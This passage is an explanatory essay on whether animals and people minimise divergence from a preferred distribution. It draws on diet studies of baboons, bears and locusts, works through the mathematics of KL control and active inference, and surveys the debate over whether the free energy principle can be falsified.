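# Do animals and people act to minimise divergence from a preferred distribution? The behavioural and neural evidence

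## What it means to say that an agent minimises divergence

Divergence minimisation is one proposed explanation of why animals and people act as they do. Most theories of choice assume that an agent tries to maximise some quantity, such as food, money or utility. Divergence minimisation assumes instead that the agent has a preferred distribution, which assigns a probability to each thing that could happen to it. The agent then acts so that what does happen matches this distribution as closely as circumstances allow. Engineers and theoretical neuroscientists developed the idea during the 2000s, mostly through theory and simulation. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) later suggested applying it to natural agents.

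In the southern winter of 2010, researchers followed a wild female baboon through the Tokai Forest near Cape Town for 30 days, from when she left her sleeping tree each morning until she climbed into one at night. *30 Days in the Life* (Johnson, Raubenheimer and colleagues, 2013) reports that she ate 85 different foods, including leaves, mushrooms, acorns, pine nuts and 16 items that came from people. Her daily intake varied widely, averaging 940 kilocalories, give or take 426. The balance of nutrients was steadier. She ate about five kilocalories of fat and carbohydrate combined for every one of protein, substituting fat and carbohydrate for each other.

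One can describe this animal as seeking the most reward, or as keeping a preferred spread, five parts to one, whatever the forest offers. Ecologists have traditionally modelled feeding as maximising intake of a single limiting resource, usually energy. A forager of that kind would eat pine nuts, which are more than two-thirds fat by dry weight, whenever it could get them. Johnson and colleagues favour the balance account, with some reason. The protein share of her diet stayed fairly constant even though the natural foods varied most in their proportions of protein and carbohydrate, so she was probably not just eating a sample of what grew there. Still, this is one animal, and the team had to extrapolate her intake for roughly 30% of her feeding time. The result also does not rule out the reward account, since a theorist can define a reward that peaks at five to one.

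### Measuring the gap between two distributions

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. If one of the baboon's kilocalories is picked at random, the probability is about 0.17 that it came from protein and about 0.83 that it came from fat or carbohydrate. Hafner and colleagues call the distribution that an agent's behaviour brings about the *actual distribution*. The *target distribution* gives the probability each outcome would have if the agent got exactly what it prefers.

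The environment can prevent an agent's actual distribution from matching its preferred one. *Macronutrient Optimization and Seasonal Diet Mixing in a Large Omnivore* reports that grizzly bears have a target of 17% protein. Before the plants green up in spring, they can eat sweetvetch roots, which are 23% protein, or hoofed animals, which range from 28% to 70%. These foods all exceed 17%, so no mixture of them can average 17%. A bear gets closest to its target by eating roots, or unusually fatty prey if it finds any.

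To put a number on "close" one needs two quantities. *Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. Take the negative logarithm of each outcome's probability, which is large when the outcome is rare, and average it over the outcomes:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

A certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 0.693, and a 90–10 split has 0.325. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.)

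The *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions. It is the average, over actual outcomes, of the log of the actual probability p divided by the target probability τ:

KL(p ‖ τ) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / τ(x) )

Suppose an animal can feed in either of two patches. It prefers to divide its days evenly between them but spends nine days in ten in the left one. Its actual distribution over the left and right patches is (0.9, 0.1), and its preferred distribution is (0.5, 0.5).

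- Left patch: 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.9 × 0.588 = 0.529
- Right patch: 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.1 × (−1.609) = −0.161
- Sum: 0.368 nats

If the animal shifts to a 70–30 split, the divergence falls to 0.082. It reaches zero only when the two distributions match, here at 50–50. The order of the distributions also matters. Swapping them, so that the average runs over the target, gives 0.511 for the same example. Hafner and colleagues average over actual outcomes, as do most of the theories in this family, but Kenny (2025) points out in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* that an agent could plan with the opposite order using much less computation.

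The divergence equals the average of −ln τ(x) over actual outcomes minus the entropy of the actual distribution, which in the example is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Hafner and colleagues paraphrase minimising it as "optimize a function but don't be too confident." An agent can lower the divergence by reaching outcomes to which the target gives high probability, which reduces the first term, and by keeping its outcomes spread out, which increases the entropy.

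This split also shows how minimising divergence relates to maximising reward. Any reward function can be turned into a target by making each outcome's target probability proportional to exp(reward). Minimising the divergence then means maximising expected reward plus entropy. *Reward maximisation* leaves out the entropy, so the agent takes the actions with the highest expected reward, whatever the spread of outcomes. In the two-patch example, an even target corresponds to equal rewards, so only a divergence minimiser has a reason to leave the left patch. As the target gets sharper, the entropy counts for less, and in the limit the two objectives coincide.

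### Where the idea came from

The idea comes partly from control engineering. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) modelled an agent that directly sets the probabilities of what happens next. The penalty at each step is the current state's penalty plus the KL divergence of the agent's chosen probabilities from the "passive dynamics", which is how the system would behave if the agent left it alone. Todorov's smallest example is a coin that is fair if the agent does nothing. Heads carries a penalty of 1 and tails carries none, so doing nothing gives an average penalty of 0.5. Forcing tails every time removes that penalty but adds a divergence of 0.693. The total is lowest, at about 0.38, when the agent biases the coin so that heads still comes up 27% of the time.

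*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) wrote the entire cost of such a problem as a single KL divergence and named the approach *KL control*. The target is built by multiplying the passive probability of each course of events by exp(−cost). For the coin, this gives 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.184 for heads and 0.5 for tails, which become 0.27 and 0.73 when rescaled to sum to 1. Todorov's optimal coin therefore matches its target exactly. Kappen had solved a related class of problems in continuous time in 2005.

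Todorov argued for the KL cost on computational grounds, because it makes the central equation linear and therefore much faster to solve. Researchers have nevertheless applied it to behaviour. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* uses Todorov's formulation to infer animals' strategies from their behaviour, and *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* builds a theory of planning on it. In that theory, a *default policy*, which is what the agent would do without deliberate control, replaces the passive dynamics. This complicates the word "preferred", because part of the target in KL control is habit, and an animal that avoids departing from a varied habit may look just like one that wants variety.

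The other root lies in the theory of perception. The *free energy principle* is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's claim that systems which persist can be described as minimising a bound on the improbability of their sensory states. Let o be what an agent senses and s the hidden state of the world that caused it. The improbability, or surprise, is −ln P(o) under the agent's model. The agent usually cannot compute this, because it would have to sum over every possible hidden state, so it works with a substitute, the variational free energy:

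F = KL( Q(s) ‖ P(s | o) ) − ln P(o)

Here Q is the agent's current belief about s. A KL divergence is never negative, so F never falls below the surprise. Perception lowers F by improving Q, and action lowers it by changing o so that the agent senses something more probable under its model.

*Active inference* is the theory of behaviour built on this principle. It treats preferences as expectations, which actions then fulfil. An animal whose model makes a normal body temperature highly probable will find cold surprising, and will shiver. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) showed in simulation that such an agent could solve the mountain-car problem, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a slope must first back away from it, without using reward, value or utility. In the model presented in *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck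 and colleagues, 2013), the agent expects its own actions to minimise the KL divergence between the states it desires and those it can attain.

Active inference agents plan by minimising *expected free energy*, which combines distance from preferred outcomes with uncertainty that the agent could resolve. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) gives its formula for two cases. If the agent can see what state it is in, expected free energy is the KL divergence from the distribution of states an action leads to, to the preferred distribution. If the state is hidden, a further term penalises situations in which observations would be ambiguous.

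In 2020, Hafner and colleagues, including Friston, combined the two roots in a single divergence, KL( p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) ), where x stands for the agent's sensory inputs and z for what the agent supplies: its beliefs, actions or skills. The target τ represents both the agent's model of the world and its preferences. Perception changes the beliefs to fit the inputs, and action changes the inputs to fit the beliefs. The paper shows that many objectives already used for artificial agents follow from this formula, but it reports no experiments. It hypothesises that intelligent agents may use especially rich world models as their targets, and proposes two tests, one of which is to model natural agents as divergence minimisers.

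Theories in this family disagree about the exact objective, which affects how to read all the later evidence. According to Hafner and colleagues, active inference agents *maximise* the probability of their inputs under the model, so an agent with nothing left to learn would settle on the single most probable input, whereas a divergence minimiser would keep *matching* the whole distribution. The two objectives differ by an entropy term. Kenny, who separates active inference from the free energy principle, also finds an entropy term between a single KL criterion and a version of expected free energy. Yet Kuhn's formula for visible states already contains the entropy. Kenny seems right that the free energy principle does not fix one exact objective. Whether a study that supports "active inference" tested matching therefore depends on which formula it fitted.

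### The rival accounts

Economists have long explained choice by *expected utility*. The agent weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Utility need not be proportional to money or food. If each extra unit adds less utility, the agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, so caution alone is not evidence against this account. Kuhn shows that a utility maximiser becomes a divergence minimiser in problems with visible states if there is a limit, measured as a KL divergence, on how far deliberation can move it from its prior probabilities.

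*Reinforcement learning* adds an account of how agents learn to choose well. They try actions, receive rewards, and adjust towards the strategy that earns the most reward over the long run. Some active inference researchers doubt that their own theory is very different. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) treats choosing a preference distribution as, in effect, designing a reward function, and suggests that what the signal is called may matter less than how cleverly the agent uses it.

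In *set-point control*, an animal holds some variable near a fixed value and corrects departures from it, as a thermostat does. This requires neither reward nor probabilities. Locusts feed in much this way. *Can the nutritional geometric framework unveil how macronutrients in pollen shape solitary* describes an experiment with 25 artificial foods in which young locusts consistently chose whatever brought their protein and carbohydrate intake closest to a target point. The target can move with age. *Body mass and growth rates predict protein intake across animals* reports that South American locusts in their third juvenile stage chose 1.37 parts protein to 1 part carbohydrate, while adults chose 1 part protein to 2.66 parts carbohydrate. Simple distance from a point describes both results, as well as the baboon's five-to-one ratio.

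An agent may also follow *simple heuristics*, rules of thumb that produce sensible behaviour without representing any goal. *The Dilemmas of the Gourmet Fly*, a review of how insects choose nutrients, cites Simpson and Abisgold's finding that locusts on a low-protein diet eat more in total because they leave shorter gaps between meals, while the meals stay the same size. A crude rule such as "start the next meal sooner when protein runs low" might produce much of the behaviour that a represented target would.

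### Three claims that need different evidence

Calling an animal a divergence minimiser may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is only that the description fits, meaning that the animal's behaviour stays close to some target distribution. This is easy to satisfy because one can always choose the actual distribution as the target, as Hafner and colleagues acknowledge. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) argue in *What is value* that reward theories are circular, because they say that behaviour maximises value and then define value as whatever behaviour maximises. They argue that active inference avoids this problem because the agent's prior beliefs have a separate origin, in a higher level of learning or in evolution. That defence works only if someone establishes the target independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

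A stronger claim is that the behaviour is optimised for this objective. To test it, a researcher has to fix the target in advance, change the circumstances, and see whether the animal shifts to the behaviour that now gives the smallest divergence. The baboon study is a partial test, since the available foods differed and her protein balance held fairly steady, but nobody controlled which foods were available. The claim could be true even if the animal's brain doesn't calculate the divergence, because natural selection could have left it with a few good rules, like the locust's shorter gaps.

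The most demanding claim is that the brain computes the divergence, or the free energy that stands in for it. In *Neural dynamics under active inference*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) separate active inference as a standard for behaviour from the "process theory" of how neurons might carry it out. In their process theory, the average voltage of a population of neurons changes in proportion to a prediction error, which is the slope of the free energy, and firing rates represent how probable the brain considers each state of the world. They show that these equations agree with existing models of neural populations and produce realistic-looking signals in simulation, but the signals still need testing against real recordings. Those tests require electrodes or direct interference with neurons; choice data are not enough. A brain might also compute the divergence accurately while the animal's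 behaviour stayed far from its target, as a bear's diet would in a spring with no roots and only lean prey.

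## Why any behaviour can be described this way, and what makes the claim testable

A thermostat turns a heater on when a room drops below 20 °C and off once it is warm enough. Suppose someone logs the temperature to the nearest degree for a month and finds that it is 19° for 20% of the time, 20° for 60% and 21° for the other 20%. If we choose this same distribution as the target, every ratio of actual to target probability is 1. The log of 1 is zero, so the KL divergence is also zero, the lowest possible value, and the room is a perfect divergence minimiser.

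This calculation works even if the thermostat doesn't. If the thermostat sticks and the room swings between 16° and 24°, a target with peaks at 16° and 24° fits equally well. A marble released in a bowl eventually stops at the bottom, and a target that gives the bottom a probability of 1 fits the marble. If someone keeps shaking the bowl, the target becomes the distribution of the marble's positions. In each case, we let the system settle, record how often it is in each state, and call that record the target. This procedure cannot fail, so its success is no evidence about thermostats, marbles or baboons. The system doesn't have to settle either, because a target can also assign probabilities to whole sequences of events, such as the life histories of a species.

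Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the KL divergence can describe any converged system "trivially by choosing its actual distribution as the target". Their conclusion repeats that, without limits on the targets, "our framework is general and can describe any system". This generality helps them compare many objectives in one notation, but it is less useful for explaining why an animal does one thing and not another.

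### Utilities have the same problem

Reward maximisation can also describe any behaviour if the theorist infers the rewards from the choices. When an animal goes left, the theorist can assign left a utility of 1 and everything else 0, and the animal has maximised its utility. If it goes right the next day, the theorist can say that its utilities changed. Economists usually prevent this by requiring choices to be consistent, so someone who picks apples over pears, and pears over plums, should not pick plums over apples. But this requirement only rules out choices if the options stay the same from one choice to the next, and a theorist can always say that an apple after lunch is a different option from an apple before lunch.

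Hafner and colleagues argue that distributions are the more general tool, because every system has a distribution but not every system has a utility function for which it is optimal. This is true only if "optimal" means better than every alternative. Suppose that, for the animal that feeds in the left patch nine days in ten, utility depends only on where it feeds. Expected utility is an average, so if one patch is worth even slightly more, the best plan is to go there every day. No pair of utilities makes a 90–10 split better than every other split. Equal utilities make every split equally good, so the animal's behaviour is optimal under them, but they don't predict which split it will choose. Both accounts can fit any behaviour, so the fact that one does so trivially is not a reason to prefer the other.

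Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour face a related difficulty. Many different reward functions produce the same behaviour, so an animal's choices alone cannot identify which one it has. If the reward is zero everywhere, all behaviour is optimal. Doubling every reward changes no choices. Giving a rat an extra unit of reward whenever it enters the left arm of a maze, and taking the unit back when it leaves, also changes no choices, provided that the rat always has to leave and that delay does not reduce the value of a reward.

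An inferred target is less ambiguous when the agent reaches it exactly, because the target must then equal the actual distribution. When the environment prevents this, different targets can produce the same behaviour. If a grizzly bear's lowest-protein food in spring is a root with 23% protein, the bear will eat roots whether its target is 10%, 17% or 20%. An ecologist who saw only the spring diet could not tell these targets apart.

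### Beliefs and preferences trade off

The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, concerns agents that are uncertain about the world. Suppose a deer hears a rustle that could be a predator or the wind. A decision rule specifies whether the deer flees for each sound it might hear. Each rule has one expected loss if there is a predator and another if there is only wind. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in both situations and better in one. According to the theorem, under fairly mild conditions, every admissible rule is the best rule for some *prior*, a set of probabilities that the agent assigns to the situations before hearing anything. So unless the deer could do better in one situation without doing worse in the other, there are beliefs that make its behaviour optimal.

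The example also shows why choices do not reveal those beliefs. The deer should flee when the expected loss from staying exceeds the expected loss from fleeing, and each expected loss multiplies a probability by a cost. Compare three deer, for each of which fleeing from the wind costs 1:

| Prior probability of a predator | Cost of staying when there is one | Probability × cost: predator | Probability × cost: wind | Ratio |
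|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 |

All three deer flee from the same sounds, those that a predator is more than half as likely to make as the wind is. One deer thinks predators are rare but dreads them. Another has no special dread but expects predators most of the time, so its prior takes the place of a preference. This kind of exchange between preferences and priors makes it possible to read models as preferences, a practice that Hafner and colleagues share with active inference and for which they cite Wald.

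Not every behaviour is optimal for some prior. If predators make more noise than wind, a deer that fled from faint rustles and stood still for loud ones would be inadmissible, and no prior would make its behaviour optimal under the same loss function. The theorem can rule out such behaviour only when the loss function is fixed and the relation between sounds and predators is known. A theorist who could adjust these as well as the prior could make any behaviour optimal.

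### Constraints on the target

The most direct remedy is to measure the target separately from the behaviour it should explain. An ecologist could let animals choose freely among many foods, take the mixture they eat as the target, and then predict what they will eat from a restricted menu. In KL control, where part of the target is the default policy, one could record what an animal does when nothing is at stake and then introduce rewards of known size. Researchers can easily believe they have measured the target separately when they have not. Madhur Mangalam, a biomechanics researcher, complains in *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) that experimenters studying how people combine sight and touch typically infer the priors from the behaviour those priors should explain.

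Another remedy is to infer the target from behaviour once and then hold it fixed while the environment changes, as in a transfer test. Suppose the 90–10 animal has reached its target, which is therefore (0.9, 0.1), and flooding then closes the left patch four days in ten. The smallest divergence the animal can now achieve is 0.31 nats, at 60–40. If it instead moves to 30–70, where the divergence is 1.03 nats, the claim is wrong, at least with that target. The test can therefore show the claim to be false. Passing it would be only weak evidence for the claim here, since a reward maximiser that likes the left patch would also go there whenever it could.

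Limiting the form of the target can also make the claim testable. If we sort the room's temperatures into ten bins, the actual distribution has nine free numbers, since the ten probabilities must add up to 1. An unrestricted target also has nine, so it can fit exactly and leaves nothing to test. A bell-shaped target has only two, its centre and its width, which leaves seven ways the actual distribution could differ from it. The sticky thermostat's distribution would fit a bell-shaped target poorly because it has two peaks.

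The claim can be tested against reward maximisation only if the target distribution doesn't depend on what the agent does. Hafner and colleagues show that ordinary reward maximisation is itself a form of divergence minimisation if the target is the agent's own actual distribution multiplied by exp(reward), because the two entropy terms cancel and only expected reward remains. They note that a similar construction recovers the expected free energy of active inference. A theorist who allows such targets has no disagreement with reward maximisation left to test.

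### Expressive models as targets

Hafner and colleagues propose a constraint of their own, which ties the target to what the agent's model of the world can predict. In their framework the target is also the agent's model, covering its inputs x and its beliefs z. They split the divergence like this:

KL( p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) ) = E KL( p(x | z) ‖ τ(x) ) − E[ ln τ(z | x) − ln p(z) ]

E is an average over what actually happens. The first term on the right is small when the agent's inputs are probable under its target. The second compares how probable the agent's beliefs are after the inputs arrive with how probable they were before, so it is large when the inputs are informative about whatever the agent has beliefs about. This term is subtracted, so an agent can lower its divergence by seeking informative inputs. This works only if inputs and beliefs are dependent under the target. Otherwise, τ(z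 | x) equals τ(z), no input can raise it, and the agent loses this reason to seek information.

Hafner and colleagues call a target that captures many such links *expressive*. An expressive model gives high probability to many different sequences of inputs, so an agent that matches it can live in a wide range of circumstances, which they call a large niche. They expect the agent to meet inputs in proportion to how well it can learn to understand them, and to avoid inputs that its kind of model can never predict. An animal able to represent only constancy might settle in a dark burrow, while one able to learn about weather, neighbours and routes would range more widely. Neither would spend long watching static on an untuned television. Hafner and colleagues hypothesise that "intelligent agents may use especially expressive models as targets".

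This is a real constraint, because a researcher could in principle measure what an animal can predict independently of where it chooses to go. Experiments on whether people and animals prefer learnable input bear on it directly. But the hypothesis has two gaps. Hafner and colleagues do not specify a threshold for calling a model especially expressive. They also allow the target to include a reward factor, which can make any input attractive or repellent whatever the model predicts. If an animal turned away from something it could easily have learned about, a defender of the hypothesis could attribute the aversion to that factor. Researchers therefore have to fix the reward factor in advance, as they would any other target.

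### The dispute over the free energy principle

People have raised the same worry about the free energy principle, the basis of active inference, and the argument there has become heated. They disagree even about what kind of statement the principle is. Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, note that it has been called a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative, among other things. Unlike a natural law, an imperative cannot turn out to be false.

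Friston holds that the free energy principle is mathematics and that only particular models built with it can be tested. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), which Friston wrote with several colleagues, describes the principle as almost tautological and "not falsifiable as a mathematical statement". The paper compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to calculate a ball's path once the particulars are known. For the free energy principle, the particulars are a *generative model*, a set of probabilities that link hidden causes to sensations. Committing to a specific generative model gives a theory that data can refute. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling active inference falsifiable and the principle a mathematical construct.

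In *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Millidge, Seth and Buckley argue that the comparison with least action is too generous to the free energy principle. Physicists who use least action make an empirical claim, they argue, because not every system's motion follows from minimising an action. In their view, the free energy principle only sets up a correspondence between two mathematical descriptions, which makes it more like Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conservation laws. A year earlier, Millidge was less sure that least action made an empirical claim. In *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), he presumed that one could find a suitable formula for any law of motion. Even if that is right, physicists use the same formula for every ball. They put in the ball's mass and the strength of gravity, which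 they have measured in other ways, and they use the same gravity for the next ball. A target distribution likewise needs to be measured independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain, and kept the same from one case to the next.

Researchers also disagree about how literally to take such models. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston explains that the brain looks "as if" it is making sense of its inputs, a phrase that marks a mathematical equivalence open to several interpretations. He considers the description exact at a suitable scale, as it is exact for an astronomer to treat the moon as a sphere. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff replies in *Response to Karl Friston* that the description is exact only in an idealised model, like Galileo's ball, which rolls up the far side of a hollow to its starting height if there is no friction. Kirchhoff does not mean this as a criticism. Robertson,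 Kiverstein and Kirchhoff argue that some free energy models describe organisms truly, if only in part, against those who regard them as useful fictions. But an equivalence that permits several interpretations cannot by itself show that a brain computes free energy. Nor can calculating a divergence from an animal's behaviour show by itself that the animal's brain computes that divergence.

Mangalam attacks the broader idea that the brain performs Bayesian inference, and the free energy principle along with it. He says defenders respond to unwelcome results by adjusting the priors, calling the inference approximate, saying the brain only behaves "as if" it performs inference, or moving to another level of analysis. One of his examples concerns predictive coding, the theory that higher brain areas send predictions to lower ones and receive errors in return. Neurons respond less to an image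 when it is repeated, and the theory's advocates expected the size of this reduction to depend on how probable the repetition was. Recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of macaques did not show this dependence. The advocates replied that the effect might appear at other scales or in other tasks.

The complaint about priors applies fully to divergence minimisation, where the target serves as the prior and is just as easy to adjust afterwards. The complaint about levels applies whenever someone defends a claim about brains by pointing to a good fit to behaviour. Mangalam's biological objections apply more narrowly. For instance, he argues that real neural fluctuations have heavier tails than the bell curves in most Bayesian models. That could refute a particular account of how neurons compute a divergence, but KL divergence can be calculated for distributions of many shapes, and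 the objection doesn't affect claims about behaviour.

Mangalam also lists results that would count against the Bayesian brain, including no difference in neural response when an experimenter violates an expectation, and persistent departures from the optimum in tasks where the experimenter has explicitly defined the priors and likelihoods. This list seems to conflict with his claim that the hypothesis is unfalsifiable, as does his argument that well-known human biases already count against it. A hypothesis cannot be both unfalsifiable and contradicted by evidence, so the two criticisms must concern different versions, one loose and one specific. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* does not make this distinction. It argues that the principle should be retired because it has not produced a single novel, testable prediction and because active inference is ordinary feedback control under another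 name.

In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019), Samuel Gershman observes that different applications of the principle use different generative models, approximations and neural implementations, so it has no fixed set of distinctive claims. When a model fails, it is hard to know which assumption was wrong. Gershman does not think this is necessarily bad, provided the assumptions of each application can be checked. An experimenter testing divergence minimisation would therefore need to check the preferred distribution, the choice of the KL divergence over other measures, and what the animal believes about its surroundings, preferably one at a time.

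### Whether the description is worth having

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, accepts that the principle is a tautology and asks whether it is a helpful one. Noether's theorem is also a tautology, he writes, but physicists keep encountering it in practical problems. He has yet to find a claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it. He illustrates this by asking what happens if a thermostat's spring is sticky, if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater starts, or if the heater can come on only once an hour. He bets that these questions are easy for people who think in terms of feedback control and hard for people who think of the system as "predicting" a constant temperature.

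This objection also applies to divergence minimisation in simple systems. One can write down a target for the sticky thermostat only after working out by other means what it does. The objection is weaker where the mechanism is unknown, as with most animals. Byrnes imagines a lizard that moves between warm and cool spots because its brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm, and recommends describing it in those terms. Roman Leventov argues in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* that finding out which algorithm best predicts the lizard's behaviour is normal scientific work. That is fair, but it means choosing between theories by how well they predict behaviour, and the principle's generality is then no reason to prefer it.

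Active inference assumes that an agent has beliefs about its own future and picks actions to minimise expected free energy. Leventov also concedes that these assumptions are inspired by the free energy principle, not derived from it. If so, active inference is not a theorem and needs evidence to support it. Divergence minimisation needs evidence too, because Hafner and colleagues assume that the agent optimises an objective and represents its uncertainty with random variables, and they list the KL divergence as a further assumption.

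Byrnes's objection to treating perception and action as one process applies only to claims about the brain. When a prediction fails, what happens instead shows what the right prediction was, but when an action fails, nothing shows which action would have been better. He concludes that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for perception and action. Leventov replies that one can still study what the coupled algorithms do together. Both can be right, because a single equation may describe an animal's behaviour even if no single circuit computes it.

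In December 2024, after Leventov's reply, Byrnes added an objection that is harder to answer. People can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. Someone in a dentist's waiting room, for example, may fully expect pain without wanting it. KL control can represent this because its target is separate from the agent's forecast. Hafner and colleagues use one distribution as both model and preference, so they need some way to separate the two. Their reward factor partly does this, but it also adds the freedom that makes the expressive-target hypothesis hard to refute.

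In The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*, the philosopher and neuroscientist David Barack accepts an untestable framework if part of it makes testable predictions. Stephanie Palmer, a theorist, adds that researchers should compare those predictions with what rival frameworks imply, and gives an example from her own work. She and her colleagues calculated the most information about the future that a population of retinal cells could carry, and found that real cells came close to that limit. Reviewers were hostile, and one reasonable worry was that the result might only restate what textbooks already said about these cells. So Palmer fitted a standard model of the cells and gave it the same stimuli. The model fell short of the limit that the real cells had nearly reached.

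## Where divergence minimisation and reward maximisation predict different behaviour

We can compare divergence minimisation with reward maximisation fairly by giving two agents the same preferences and working out what each would do. One agent minimises divergence from a target distribution, while the other maximises reward, with rewards set to the logarithms of the same target probabilities. Any difference in behaviour then comes from the objective.

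Because the log of a ratio is a difference of two logs, the KL divergence equals the average of −ln τ(x) minus the entropy H(p). Minimising it is therefore the same as maximising the expected log target probability plus the entropy:

E[ln τ(x)] + H(p)

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call E[ln τ(x)] on its own the "evidence objective" and treat it as the probabilistic form of reward maximisation. An agent with this objective seeks outcomes that its target makes probable, however varied they are, while a divergence minimiser also seeks entropy in its outcomes.

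Suppose a monkey gets one piece of food each morning. Its target distribution is 50% grape, 30% banana and 20% nut, and it can produce any mixture.

| What the monkey takes | Expected log target | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape every morning | −0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 62.5% grape, 37.5% banana | −0.885 | 0.662 | 0.223 |
| 50% grape, 30% banana, 20% nut | −1.030 | 1.030 | 0 |
| A third of each | −1.169 | 1.099 | 0.070 |

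If the reward for each food is the log of its target probability, a reward maximiser takes the grape every morning, because no mix of foods has a higher average reward. A divergence minimiser matches the target distribution instead, which reduces its divergence to zero, whereas always taking the grape would give a divergence of 0.693 nats. It wouldn't take each food a third of the time, even though that gives more entropy than matching, because it would then take nuts more often than the target specifies.

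Millidge and colleagues ran a continuous version of this comparison. Their target was the sum of two bell curves, centred on 1 and 4, and the agent's predicted future could be any two bell curves. The prediction shrank to a thin spike at the target's highest point under the evidence objective, but almost exactly matched the whole target under the divergence objective.

### When both accounts predict the same thing

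The two predictions differ less as the target narrows. If we multiply all the monkey's rewards by five, the target becomes 92% grape, 7% banana and 1% nut, and taking the grape every morning gives a divergence of only 0.084 nats. Multiplying them by ten reduces the divergence to 0.006 nats. So an animal that always takes the same food might be a reward maximiser, or a divergence minimiser with a narrow target. To tell them apart, a researcher needs separate evidence that the target is broad.

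The accounts also agree when the agent cannot change the entropy of its outcomes. For example, a kingfisher might be able to aim its dive anywhere but always land within the same scatter around its aim. If it always uses the same aim, the entropy is the same whichever aim it chooses, so both objectives favour the aim with the highest expected log probability under the preferred distribution. An experiment can therefore distinguish the accounts only if the options differ in how varied their outcomes are, or if the animal can mix them.

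Variety over time is weak evidence for divergence minimisation, because a reward maximiser with diminishing returns also varies its choices. A monkey that has eaten grapes all week may take a nut on Sunday because one more grape is worth less to it than the first. The two accounts are easier to distinguish when there is only one piece of food and no earlier or later meal to balance it against.

### A coin flip between two equally good outcomes

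Suppose the monkey will get a single piece of fruit, and its target distribution is 50% grape and 50% banana. A guaranteed grape or a guaranteed banana each gives a divergence of 0.693 nats. If a fair coin decides which fruit it gets, the divergence is zero. The divergence minimiser therefore strictly prefers the coin flip, even though it likes the two fruits equally.

An expected-utility maximiser cannot prefer tossing a coin between two equally good options to choosing one outright. This follows from the *independence axiom*, under which anyone who likes A at least as much as B must also like "A with probability α, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability α, otherwise C". Suppose A and B are equally good, and C is B itself. The mixture of A and B must then be as good as the mixture of B and B, which is just B. Attitudes to risk make no difference, because they affect how the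 agent compares a gamble with a sure outcome of intermediate value, and here both possible results have the same value.

The preference for mixing is general. Take any two distributions p and q, and a coin that gives p with probability α and q otherwise. Call the resulting mixture m. Then

KL(m ‖ τ) = α KL(p ‖ τ) + (1 − α) KL(q ‖ τ) − [α KL(p ‖ m) + (1 − α) KL(q ‖ m)]

The quantity in square brackets is positive whenever p and q differ and the coin could land either way, so a mixture has a lower divergence from the target than the average of its parts. For a fair coin and two different certain outcomes, this reduction is 0.693 nats whatever the target is. The monkey would therefore give up the flip for a sure nut only if its target made the nut more than twice as probable as either fruit. With a target of 25% grape, 25% banana and 50% nut, the flip and the sure nut both have a divergence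 of 0.693 nats.

This prediction depends on how finely the target distinguishes between outcomes. If the monkey's target only specifies "fruit", then grape and banana count as the same outcome and the coin adds nothing. A defender of divergence minimisation could use this to explain away a monkey that ignored the coin. To prevent that, an experimenter would need to show beforehand that the monkey cares which fruit it gets, for instance by showing that it turns down either fruit after eating a lot of it.

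Economists also have theories of why someone might randomise on purpose. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, trace the idea to Mark Machina, who pointed out in 1985 that people with suitably curved preferences over lotteries would want to randomise between them. In their model, as in divergence minimisation, the agent randomises to get a better distribution of final outcomes, not because it enjoys randomising.

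However, their agent never chooses a distribution of money when a plainly better one is available, meaning one with at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a higher chance of reaching some. A divergence minimiser can choose the worse distribution. If its target gives a $1 prize a probability of one third and a $2 prize two thirds, it will take the $1 a third of the time, even when it could always take the $2. It would be striking to see someone who understood the choice do this. Experimenters have offered people both paid coin flips and plainly worse options, so there are data to test this prediction.

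### Telling a taste for variety from noise

Suppose instead that a researcher sees only how often the monkey takes each food. If the nuts run out, a divergence minimiser with the 50–30–20 target takes grapes 62.5% of the time and bananas 37.5%, which keeps their ratio at five to three. A familiar model in economics predicts the same thing.

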